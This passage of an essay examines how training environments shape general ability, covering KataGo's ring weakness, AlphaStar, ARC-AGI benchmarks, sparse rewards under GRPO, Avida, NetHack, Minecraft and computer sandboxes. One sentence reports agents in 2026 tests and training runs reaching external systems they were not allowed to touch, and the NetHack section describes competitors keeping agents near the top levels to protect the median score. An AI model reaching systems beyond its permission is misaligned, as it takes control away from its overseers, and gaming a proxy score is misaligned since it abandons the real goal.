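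That leaves self-play as a likely cause, as Tseng and colleagues suggest, though they did not test it directly. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, a player's opponent is part of its environment. In self-play the opponent is a copy with the same blind spots, so misjudging a ring goes unpunished unless the copy happens to learn how to exploit the mistake. The rules of Go reward a correct understanding of rings, but KataGo's training environment seems to have rewarded it very rarely, so an environment can require less skill than the game it is built on.

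Comparing KataGo with people is a little unfair, because nobody can freeze a copy of a grandmaster and play millions of games against it, so we don't know what strange weaknesses such an attack would find in humans. But what KataGo learned about rings was closer to a list of cases than to a rule. It kept losing to new variations after a great deal of training on old ones, while beginners can learn to defend against rings from a short explanation.

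The attacks also limit what the game results can show about the demand for generality. A superhuman program proves that a narrow policy can score very high, but not that a more general policy couldn't score higher. In Go, there was clearly room to improve on KataGo. The practical problem for a designer is that a narrow policy may collect nearly all the reward available during training, leaving little more for a more general policy to gain.

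### StarCraft II

In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources and build armies in real time, and can see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. In 2019 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* that their program AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of the game's ranked human players. AlphaStar did not reach the clear superiority over humans that programs had achieved in chess and Go.

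AlphaStar could not search as AlphaZero does, because the positions of its opponent's units were hidden and it had something like $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. DeepMind instead began by training it to imitate recordings of 971,000 human games. These gave it sensible openings and build orders that an agent acting at random would almost never discover. DeepMind then trained it in a league of many agents, some of which trained only to exploit weaknesses in the main ones. The variety of opponents was meant to prevent the blind spots that self-play can leave.

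StarCraft players see only part of the map, but the rules are fixed and each match has a definite winner. DeepMind could also use the game's own software as a perfect simulator and run many copies in parallel. It still trained a separate main AlphaStar agent for each of the game's three factions, which have different units.

### Puzzles built to resist memorisation

Go and StarCraft players can practise without limit on the same game they will be tested on. François Chollet designed his ARC puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to prevent this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards: people wrote all the puzzles by hand,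 each one follows a different logic, and the puzzles used for official scoring are secret. Solving the puzzles takes no language or specialist facts, only ideas that children have by about age four, such as that objects persist and can be counted.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but more intricate puzzles, whose rules apply in sequence or depend on context. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds to solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2. The foundation, which runs the tests and an annual competition, says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, meaning that at least two of the people who tried each puzzle solved it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average individual scores about 60%.

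Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of handwritten grid operations. In 2024 the best open-source competition entry reached 53.5% with a network that kept training on the examples in each new puzzle before answering it. Large commercial models then improved very quickly. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues say that every approach does two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 and infer a fundamental limitation, but the Gemini scores in their own survey show a much smaller drop.

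The foundation believes that models got there partly by a method its safeguards did not cover. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC style, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically, train it on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeat the process millions of times. This can work even if no secret puzzle leaks. If the practice puzzles cover the range of possible puzzles densely enough, most secret puzzles will resemble one the model has already solved, leaving it little to work out for itself. The training in effect gives the model the list of codes from the lever rooms, except that each entry covers many similar puzzles.

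Puzzles that require more steps are much harder to cover densely with generated examples. Suppose, for illustration, that every puzzle applies a sequence of basic operations chosen from a stock of 100. There are 10,000 sequences of two operations, so a million generated puzzles would cover each one about a hundred times. There are 100 million sequences of four operations, so the same million puzzles would cover at most 1% of them. Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning, according to Vahdati and colleagues. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles need longer chains, so covering them densely should take much more computation, though a developer with enough computing power could still attempt it.

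### How much the colour code proves

The foundation's main published evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store grids as numbers from 0 to 9, and the official display gives each number a colour. The prompt contained only the numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the official display. Randomly matching ten colours to ten numbers would get both right about one time in ninety, and the model had no obvious reason to mention colours at all.

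This is strong evidence that the model's training data included ARC material. But the public puzzles had been online since 2019, along with years of papers, software and discussion that use the same colour code. A model could learn the colour code from those without training on a generated puzzle. So the slip is only weak evidence of training on a dense sample, and it gives almost no indication of how many points such training would have added. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, or measure how much it helped.

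Better evidence that the method works at all comes from NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition. It relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a fairly small model, though that is still far below 84.6%. Some narrow systems also do quite well on ARC-AGI-1 without any dense sample. CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters, trains only on the examples in the puzzle it is solving, and it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

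A cleaner experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one with generated ARC-style puzzles and one without, and compare their scores. The foundation can't do this with companies' models. It has instead recommended that secret test puzzles differ in kind from the public ones, and has moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games. Its explanation could become impossible to refute, because anyone could attribute any high score to hidden practice. The foundation doesn't explain every high score this way, and it credits recent models with some real ability to adapt to new problems.

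### Two replies to the historical argument

One reply is that experts who misjudged chess and other past tasks may still be right about the next one. The record of misjudgements is also a biased sample. Researchers chose chess, Go and StarCraft partly because they have fixed rules and clear winners and can be simulated quickly with little computing power. These features let narrow systems succeed through search and mass practice rather than general ability. A task without them, such as running a school, might demand far more. Nobody keeps a list of the tasks that experts thought needed general intelligence and that narrow systems still fail at.

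I think this reply succeeds against any claim that no task demands general intelligence.

A task's difficulty for humans is poor evidence that it requires general intelligence. If a task has exact rules, a perfect simulator and automatic scoring, a designer has good reason to expect that some narrow policy will do well at it.

The other reply is that the systems that now master hard tests are far more general than the game programs were. Deep Blue could only play chess, while models of the kind that do well on ARC-AGI-2 also write software, and in 2025 such systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The argument's claim that the system could do nothing else is false of them. In 2020, Ngo already accepted that the breadth of GPT-3, an early large language model, was a reason to think that the environment mattered less than he had supposed. He still saw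 a weaker version of the old pattern, because GPT-3 handled language very well but arguably could not reason.

But a general system can pass a test that doesn't require generality, just as a mathematician can pass a test of multiplication. These models also got much of their breadth from pretraining on human text, so their scores aren't evidence that training on ARC puzzles alone would produce similar breadth.

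On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Deep Think, a general model, scored 84.6%, and NVARC's specialised entry scored 24%. This gap doesn't directly measure how much the test demands generality, because Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $13.62 per puzzle, nearly seventy times NVARC's cost of about $0.20, and the scores come from different sets of puzzles. Finding out how much of the gap is due to generality would require giving a specialised system the same budget and running both on the same puzzles.

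## Why a task can be too hard to learn from

A task that only a general system could master may still be useless for training one. If a beginner never succeeds, every attempt earns the same reward, so the training algorithm has no basis for reinforcing one way of acting over another. A designer therefore has to consider learnability as well as what the task demands. Learnability is how far an environment gives a learner feedback it can use to improve from its present level.

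Researchers call a reward sparse if the agent almost always receives zero. A reward can come late without being sparse in this sense. AlphaZero received its reward only at the end of each game, but a player facing a copy of itself wins about half its games of Go, however badly it plays.

### The lever room, with and without a light

The lever room's door opens for only one of the $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ sequences of ten pulls, so an agent that pulls at random needs that many attempts on average to open it. Never repeating a sequence would roughly halve that number.

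Now suppose a light comes on after each correct pull, and the agent remembers which pulls lit it. Guessing at random takes four tries on average to find each correct lever, so the agent needs about 40 pulls for the whole sequence. Even if each wrong pull sends the agent back to the start, it needs only about 31 attempts, because it makes 30 wrong guesses on average before completing the sequence. If the sequence had twenty pulls, the agent would need about 80 pulls with the light and about a trillion attempts without it.

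The code and the best way to open the door are the same in both rooms, but the agent learns far more from a failure when it has the light. Without the light, a failed attempt rules out one sequence in a million, which gives the agent about 0.0000014 bits of information about the 20-bit code. With the light, a wrong pull rules out one lever in four, which gives it about 0.4 bits.

The loss landscape of the dark room slopes towards the code, but only very slightly. The expected reward is the product of ten probabilities, one for each correct pull, and each starts at 1/4. Raising the first probability by $\delta$ raises the expected reward by $\delta/4^9$, or $\delta/262{,}144$. An algorithm that estimates this slope from a few thousand attempts will nearly always get exactly zero. Ngo's hard-paths hypothesis is mainly about learners that get stuck in local minima, but a plateau like this one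 can stop a learner just as effectively.

### When every attempt in a group fails

Language models run into the same problem under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which values attempt $i$ by comparing its reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt earns the same reward $C$, the average is also $C$, and every numerator is $C-C=0$. As *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) points out, the problem then contributes nothing to the update, whether the model failed or succeeded every time.

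The chance of avoiding this depends on the model's success rate $p$. In a group of $G$ independent attempts, all succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, a calculation that also appears in *Goldilocks RL* (2026). The group is mixed with the remaining probability, $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. For groups of 16 this gives:

| Success rate $p$ | Chance of a mixed group | $p(1-p)$ |
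|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,048,576 (dark lever room) | 0.0015% | 0.000001 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 99.997% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 81.5% | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 14.9% | 0.0099 |

At a success rate of 0.001, the model makes about 1,000 attempts for every mixed group it gets. Larger groups don't reduce that number. A group of 1,000 would be mixed 63% of the time, but it would also take 1,000 attempts.

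When only one attempt in a group succeeds, the formula gives it a lot of weight. One success among 16 attempts gets a value of about +3.9, while each success in a group where half the attempts succeed gets +1. This makes good use of a rare success, but it is risky because the model may have guessed the answer or made two errors that cancelled out, and training will reinforce every step of that attempt.

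*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO at successive points in training and finds that the model's relative performance is worse when a larger share of problems has no correct attempt (correlation −0.86). This fits the theory but is weak evidence of cause, since a model that is worse for any reason will fail more problems on every attempt.

The zero comes from comparing attempts with one another, and other scoring rules avoid it. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) examines a rule that gives +1 to every correct attempt and −1 to every wrong one, whatever the rest of the group did. A group of failures then pushes the model away from everything it tried. The paper proves that, on average, this raises the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds. The rule would hardly help in the dark lever room, because steering away from 16 wrong codes leaves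 more than a million others. It should help more when failed attempts share a mistake that the model can stop making.

### Why p(1 − p) measures learnability

The last column of the table, $p(1-p)$, is a common measure of how much an agent can learn from a task. *No Regrets* (2024) adopts it from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues, and explains $p$ as how likely the agent is to have a success to learn from and $1-p$ as how much it could still improve. The product is zero when the task is impossible or already mastered, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time.

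It is also the variance of the reward. A reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has an average of $p$. Its square has the same average, since $1^2=1$ and $0^2=0$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathbb{E}[r^2]-\mathbb{E}[r]^2=p-p^2=p(1-p)$$

GRPO learns only from differences between rewards, so the variance indicates how much it has to work with.

The same expression appears as a slope in a very small model. Let a single parameter $\theta$ control the success rate through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

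$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}},\qquad \frac{dp}{d\theta}=p(1-p)$$

A small change in $\theta$ improves the success rate 250 times as much at $p=0.5$ as at $p=0.001$.

A real network is more complicated, because its tasks share parameters and practice on one can change the success rate on another. The existing proof shows that an agent improves fastest where $p(1-p)$ is highest, but *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) acknowledges that it needs strong assumptions and a very simplified setting. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound on the learning signal for language models. That bound peaks at 0.5, but the signal itself may peak elsewhere. The general shape, low at both ends and high in the middle, is safer to rely on than the exact formula.

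A high $p(1-p)$ doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn, either. An agent that predicts fair coin tosses will succeed half the time, which maximizes $p(1-p)$, but it can't improve with practice. *Goldilocks RL* also notes that a predicted success rate near one half may mean that the predictor can't tell very easy questions from very hard ones. If a model always gets the same half of the questions in a set right and the other half wrong, its average success rate is 0.5, but GRPO gets no learning signal from any of them.

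Learnability also depends on what the agent already knows. An agent that knows seven of the ten pulls in the lever room opens the door one time in 64, and about 22% of its groups of 16 are mixed. Methods that choose tasks automatically therefore have to keep re-estimating $p$ as the agent improves.

### Simpler functions as stepping stones

The obvious remedy for a sparse reward is to reward simpler achievements as well. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports one of the clearest tests of this. The experiment used Avida, a digital evolution system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time.

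Each population began with 3,600 identical copies of a program 50 instructions long, which could reproduce but do nothing else. Random copying errors changed, added or deleted instructions. A program that correctly computed any of nine logic functions ran faster and so reproduced faster. The simplest function doubled a program's speed, and the most complex, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU takes two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

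When all nine functions earned a reward, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. None of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, even though they went through more genomes: about 21 million different ones on average, compared with 12 million in the populations that had all nine rewards.

Lenski and colleagues also ran 36 versions of the experiment, each with ten populations, in which one or two of the simpler functions were not rewarded. EQU evolved at least once in every version, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall. So the populations needed rewards for some simpler functions, but no particular function or pair was essential.

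The simpler functions helped because EQU could reuse their parts. In a population that the researchers traced step by step, the first program to compute EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and it also used 22 of those for simpler functions. Programs received no reward for partly computing EQU, but selection had preserved the shared parts because they were already useful for the simpler functions.

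Fitness sometimes fell on the way to EQU. In the same population, the mutation immediately before EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that computed EQU, the program could no longer compute it. A population can keep a few badly adapted members long enough for a later mutation to produce a function like EQU. Gradient descent adjusts a single network along the local slope, so it may have more trouble with a step that first lowers performance, and the experiment is only a rough guide to how neural networks learn.

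### NetHack and its substitutes for winning

NetHack is a dungeon game, first released in 1987, in which the player must descend more than 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and get out. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and death is permanent. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned it into a training environment in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, and they illustrate what the game involves by describing how to get past Medusa's island. The hero has to cross water that rusts armour and ruins scrolls, and a kraken may drown him. A can of grease protects his bag from the wet and his armour from the kraken's grip, unless the can is cursed, in which case it makes him drop his weapon. Medusa's gaze kills, but he can cover his eyes with a towel or turn her gaze back on her with a mirror.

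Even experts usually take tens of thousands of turns to win NetHack. An untrained agent that acts at random has practically no chance of winning, so if winning were the only reward, it would have almost nothing to learn from. Küttler and colleagues therefore supplied smaller tasks, such as finding the stairs, eating and collecting gold. In 2020 they judged that winning was out of reach for machine learning for the foreseeable future, and recommended comparing agents on the game's own score.

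Randomly generated dungeons are more demanding because an agent can't memorise its way through them, but they also rule out one way of coping with sparse reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game known for sparse reward, a method called Go-Explore succeeded by memorising the moves that led back to places it had already reached, then exploring from there. This works only if the same moves always have the same effect.

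Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that handwritten programs took the top three places in the competition, ahead of neural networks. The winner's median score was 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry, which itself relied heavily on handwritten rules. Even the winner's score was not far above a beginner's, and no entry came close to winning the game. Human games that end in a win score about 7 million on average.

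Hambro and colleagues give sparse reward as one reason the neural agents struggled. Programmers could write into the handwritten agents that finding a town or eating a fresh corpse was a good idea, while the neural agents had to discover it. But sparse reward can't be the whole explanation. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) trained neural networks to imitate a large set of games played by the winning program, which removes much of the need to stumble on good moves. The networks improved considerably, but scaling them up was not enough to match the program.

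The competition also showed that pursuing a substitute score can lead agents away from the real goal. It ranked entries by wins, then by median score. Nobody won, so the median decided the ranking, and weak characters lowered the median. Some competitors kept their agents on the top levels, where monsters are less dangerous. This protects weak characters, but winning requires descending to the bottom, and agents that stayed near the top often starved.

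Language models usually don't learn NetHack from scratch, because their pretraining data includes text about the game. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's progress as the share of human games that went on to win after reaching the same dungeon depth and experience level. The best episode on the public leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.6%. GPT-5.6 with a searchable log of everything that had happened reached 25.7% in its best first episode, and 40.8% in the best of its runs of five episodes. These are the best results from several tries, and all five episodes in a run used the same random seed, so some knowledge of the dungeon could carry over. In Craftax, a related survival game, GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% of the maximum reward in the one episode that *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) ran with it.

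A learner that can read may learn more from the record of a failure than from the reward alone. If a game's hero starves, the reward is a single low number, but the record shows what killed him. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, tested this kind of learning without changing the models' parameters. After every ten games, the model studied the records and revised a collection of notes and tools for later games. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its average score from about 2,000 to about 6,000 over 40 rounds. For example, after one hero died while praying, the model wrote a rule to pray only through a small program it had made, and in a later game the prayer healed the hero.

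The five other models in the NetHack test improved much less or got worse, so a detailed record doesn't guarantee learning. The results also aren't comparable with the 2021 scores. Singh and colleagues gave the models an expert guide and had them play only the Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, whereas competition entries had to play every type of character.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Finding a diamond in Minecraft became a standard challenge for reinforcement learning because a player must complete many steps first. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto reported that their algorithm DreamerV3 learned to do it from scratch, without recordings of human play. DreamerV3 learns a model of how its environment responds and trains its policy largely on sequences of events that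 the model predicts.

The agent earned a point the first time in each episode that it obtained each of twelve items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The first eleven are steps towards the diamond. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break faster than in the normal game, because an agent that still acts mostly at random will hardly ever hold down the same button long enough to break one.

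The twelve rewards were not enough by themselves, and the learning algorithm also mattered. Other algorithms trained with the same rewards got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. The last step is hard because diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, and the agent gets no reward between the pickaxe and the diamond. The experiment doesn't show that DreamerV3 could have found a diamond if the diamond had been the only item rewarded.

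### When the goal itself misleads the search

Rewarding the agent for getting closer to the goal avoids the need to choose milestones. But Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that this often fails when the goal is ambitious, because the steps that lead to it may look nothing like it. In such cases the agent gets plenty of feedback, unlike with sparse reward, but the feedback steers it away from the steps it needs to take.

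They tested the idea by evolving controllers for simulated robots in a maze. One method favoured the robots that finished closest to the exit. In the harder of two mazes, several dead ends ran close to the exit as the crow flies, while the real route began by leading away from it. The other method, novelty search, ignored the exit entirely. It scored each robot by how far its finishing point $x$ lay from the $k$ nearest finishing points $\mu_i$ of other robots, past and present:

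$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Once many robots had finished in the dead ends, finishing there no longer scored well, and the only way to get somewhere new was to steer round more corners. Novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with only 3 of 40 when robots were rewarded for getting close to the exit.

Stanley and Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) gives an example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked. Stanley bred a picture of a car from a picture of an alien's face, whose eyes became the wheels. Someone trying to breed a car would have had no reason to keep the face. A search that kept only improvements would likewise have discarded the harmful mutation that came just before EQU.

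Novelty search also has limits. The maze was small and closed, so the robots eventually ran out of new places that were easy to reach. When Lehman and Stanley opened part of the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside forever, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. It also wouldn't help in the dark lever room, because each wrong code is as new as any other, so looking for new ones amounts to trying them all.

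### Whether the designer has already solved the task

One objection to intermediate rewards is that they build the designer's solution into the environment. The twelve Minecraft items are close to a recipe for getting a diamond. The agent still has to learn how to find a tree and dig for iron, which is hard, but it doesn't have to work out that a furnace is worth building. A designer can list the steps to a diamond because players already know them, but nobody has a comparable list for general intelligence. An agent that depends on such lists may also be helpless on a problem without one.

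There is a partial answer in the mathematics of reward. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add hints without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ for how promising it looks, and adds a bonus to each step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In the lever room, let $\Phi$ be 0.1 for each correct pull so far, and zero after a mistake or at the end of the episode. With $\gamma=1$, each correct pull before the last earns a bonus of 0.1, and a mistake or the end of the episode subtracts all the bonuses collected so far. The bonuses add up to zero in every episode, so the agent can't use them to raise its total reward. They help algorithms that evaluate an action by what happens on the next step or two. They don't help GRPO if it compares only the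 total rewards of whole attempts, because the total bonus is always zero.

This keeps the hints from changing the goal, but the designer still has to know which states are promising. Novelty search needs less of this knowledge, but still needs some. Lehman and Stanley had to choose a robot's finishing point as the measure of its behaviour. If they had compared the robots by how often each turned left, a robot could have scored well by spinning on the spot.

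Lenski and colleagues anticipate a version of the objection, in which a critic might say they made the result too easy to get by studying a complex function that could be built from simpler, useful ones. They reply that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. The reply works for their purpose, which was to find out whether complex features can evolve in this way. It is less helpful to a designer of training environments, who has to supply a world in which the simpler skills are useful and may not know what those skills are.

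Still, rewards differ in how much of the solution they reveal. The Avida rewards covered a range of simple functions, which the populations that evolved EQU combined in many different ways, whereas the Minecraft rewards follow a single route. Lenski and colleagues tested how much their populations depended on particular rewards by removing one or two at a time, and a designer could do the same with the twelve Minecraft items. If DreamerV3 still found diamonds without rewards for the stick and the furnace, it would be working out more of the solution itself.

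## What an environment lets an agent do, see and remember

A reward only helps an agent that can find out how to earn it. What it can find out depends on the actions it can take, what it can observe, and what it can keep from one attempt to the next. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), the psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordances" for what an environment offers an animal. Affordances depend on both the animal and its surroundings. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height is different for an adult and a toddler, so the same bench may afford sitting to one and climbing to the other.

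Khimya Khetarpal and her co-authors gave the idea a form for reinforcement learning in *What Can I Do Here?* (2020). For each action $a$ they specify an intent $I_a(s)$, the distribution of next states that the action should produce from state $s$. The distribution it really produces is $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$. The agent's affordances are the pairs of state and action for which the two are close enough:

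$$\mathcal{AF}=\{(s,a) : d\big(I_a(s),\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\varepsilon\}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two distributions and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Suppose the intent of pulling a lever is that the lever ends up down. A strong robot has this affordance, but if the lever is stiff, a weaker robot in the same room may not. A planner that considers only afforded actions has fewer possibilities to search and can learn a model of them from less data. But it may miss a useful action that no intent describes.

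Designers can use the word more broadly, for any action, observation, tool, record or partner that an environment makes available to a particular agent.

### Opportunities to learn

An environment that lets an agent do a task may not let it learn the task. An airliner's cockpit has everything a trained pilot needs to fly the plane, but a beginner is better off in a flight simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, the same landing can be repeated twenty times, a recording shows what went wrong, and an instructor can stop the exercise to explain.

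The lever rooms show how much can depend on this. In the version with many rooms, each room has its own code, which is spelled out by the marks on the wall. If the walls are wiped clean, all the rooms look alike. An agent that already knew a room's code could still open the door, but nothing in one room has any bearing on the code of the next. However many rooms it has practised in, no policy can open a new one at the first attempt more than about one time in a million. Training can carry only old codes from room to room in the network's parameters, and these don't help with a new room.

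Now suppose the light again comes on after each correct pull, the agent stays in one room for many attempts, and a wrong pull sends it back to the start. An agent that remembers which levers failed makes 1.5 wrong guesses per position on average, so it opens the door after about 16 attempts. An agent that sees the same lights but whose memory is erased after each attempt needs about a million. "Try the levers in turn and keep the ones that light up" is a modest rule, but a general one because it works in every room. Without marks or memory, there is no such rule to learn, however long the agent practises.

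*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 games built around this kind of discovery. Each game appears as short strings of text, and the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Many games include a creative mode, a separate space with similar rules where the player can experiment without using up the level's limited steps or losing lives. In one game, a player who has learned to bridge a barrier meets one three times as wide. Experimenting in creative mode, the player finds that standing on a particular symbol triples the bridge's length, then goes back and uses this in the real level.

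Battleday and colleagues also gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, with no advice on strategy. It won 69 of the 70 games, compared with 18 when it had to discover the rules itself, and it almost stopped using creative mode. So the model could already plan well enough to win, and mostly lacked knowledge of the rules. But being told the rules did not make it better at discovering the rules of a new game.

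### Whether flexible interaction can be simulated

Ngo conjectured in 2020 that flexible interaction with the world would be hard to simulate, and ordinary video games support this fairly well. Anyone with a real rope and plank can make a swing, but in most games the player can make one only if a programmer planned for it. A game with 100 kinds of object has 4,950 pairs that might affect each other, and usually nearly all of those pairs do nothing. Some games avoid this problem by providing a few parts that combine freely. For example, Minecraft players have built working computers out of its redstone circuits, which the developers had not programmed into the game as computers.

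Another approach is to generate the world with a neural network, so that nobody has to program the objects. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, produces a scene from a written description and continues it frame by frame as the user moves through it. DeepMind acknowledged in its announcement that the agent can do little beyond moving around. A person can type in an event, such as a change in the weather, but the agent doesn't cause it. DeepMind also reported that several agents in one world remain difficult to model and that a session lasts only minutes. Project Genie, the prototype that Google opened to some subscribers in January 2026, limited each world to 60 seconds.

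Generated worlds may pose a deeper problem for learners because a lever in such a world has no mechanism behind it. When an agent pulls the lever, the network only predicts what usually follows. An agent could learn to navigate there, but experimenting to find a hidden rule makes sense only if the rule stays the same during the experiment.

Computers are the clearest exception to Ngo's conjecture, because a simulated computer is itself a computer, so the designer doesn't have to foresee every use of a file or a program. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a sandbox (a sealed-off computer with an internet connection) and three tools: a command line, a file editor and a command to finish. The tasks covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, questions about long documents, and writing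 to precise instructions, but not programming.

The models used the sandbox in ways nobody had set up for them. For a chemistry problem that gave only the names of compounds, one model installed Java and then a program that turns chemical names into molecular structures. Another model had to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. It wrote a script to search combinations and found 363 that met the conditions.

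Access to the sandbox raised the mathematics scores of six of the seven models by between 4 and 16 percentage points. The score of the seventh and smallest, Qwen3-4B, fell from 46.0% to 32.5%. It took nearly twice as many turns as the others and rarely did anything useful with them. Like Gibson's bench, the sandbox offered different things to different users. The stronger models did not improve in every subject either. GPT-5's score in biomedicine fell from 55.8% to 49.0%.

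A sandbox lets an agent interact flexibly only with things that exist on a computer, so Ngo's conjecture is still relevant to the physical world. Sandboxes connected to real systems also carry risk. In 2026, agents in tests and training runs accessed external systems they were not supposed to touch, so developers paused some training.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can discover what a small, unfamiliar world lets it do. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a set of 135 turn-based games. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses from at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player can't rely on a green light meaning "go".

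Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial that shows the player the basic interaction, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The designers rejected games that only made a single mechanic bigger. They also checked that the games differed enough that one short rule couldn't replace separate solutions. To do this, they wrote programs to solve the games, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

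Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level without having seen the game before. The foundation's statement that humans can solve all the games is therefore weak evidence of how well the average person would do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

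The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful human took $h_l$ actions on level $l$ and the AI system took $a_l$, the level's score is

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

and an uncompleted level scores zero. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. (Official runs stop a system once it has used five times the human number, so in practice a completed level is worth at least 4%.) Thinking costs nothing. Only actions that affect the game count, so the measure penalises a system that tries everything and rewards one that learns a lot from each move.

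The score for a game is an average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on:

$$E=\frac{\sum_l l\,S_l}{\sum_l l}$$

A cap stops very efficient play on a few levels from making up for levels the system never completed. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a system that completes only the tutorial scores at most 1/21, or about 5%.

When the games came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 non-public games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the next generation of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, and describes what went wrong in 160 recorded games. The models often recognized what an action did but not what it was for. They also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones and tried actions that would only make sense in those. For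 example, GPT-5.5 took a game about combining keys for Breakout, the arcade game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball.

In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching their shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. Designers who start with easy levels to make a world learnable face this risk, because an easy level may reward a wrong theory as much as a right one, and the agent then carries the wrong theory into later levels.

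Scores rose quickly over the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

### What the harness keeps

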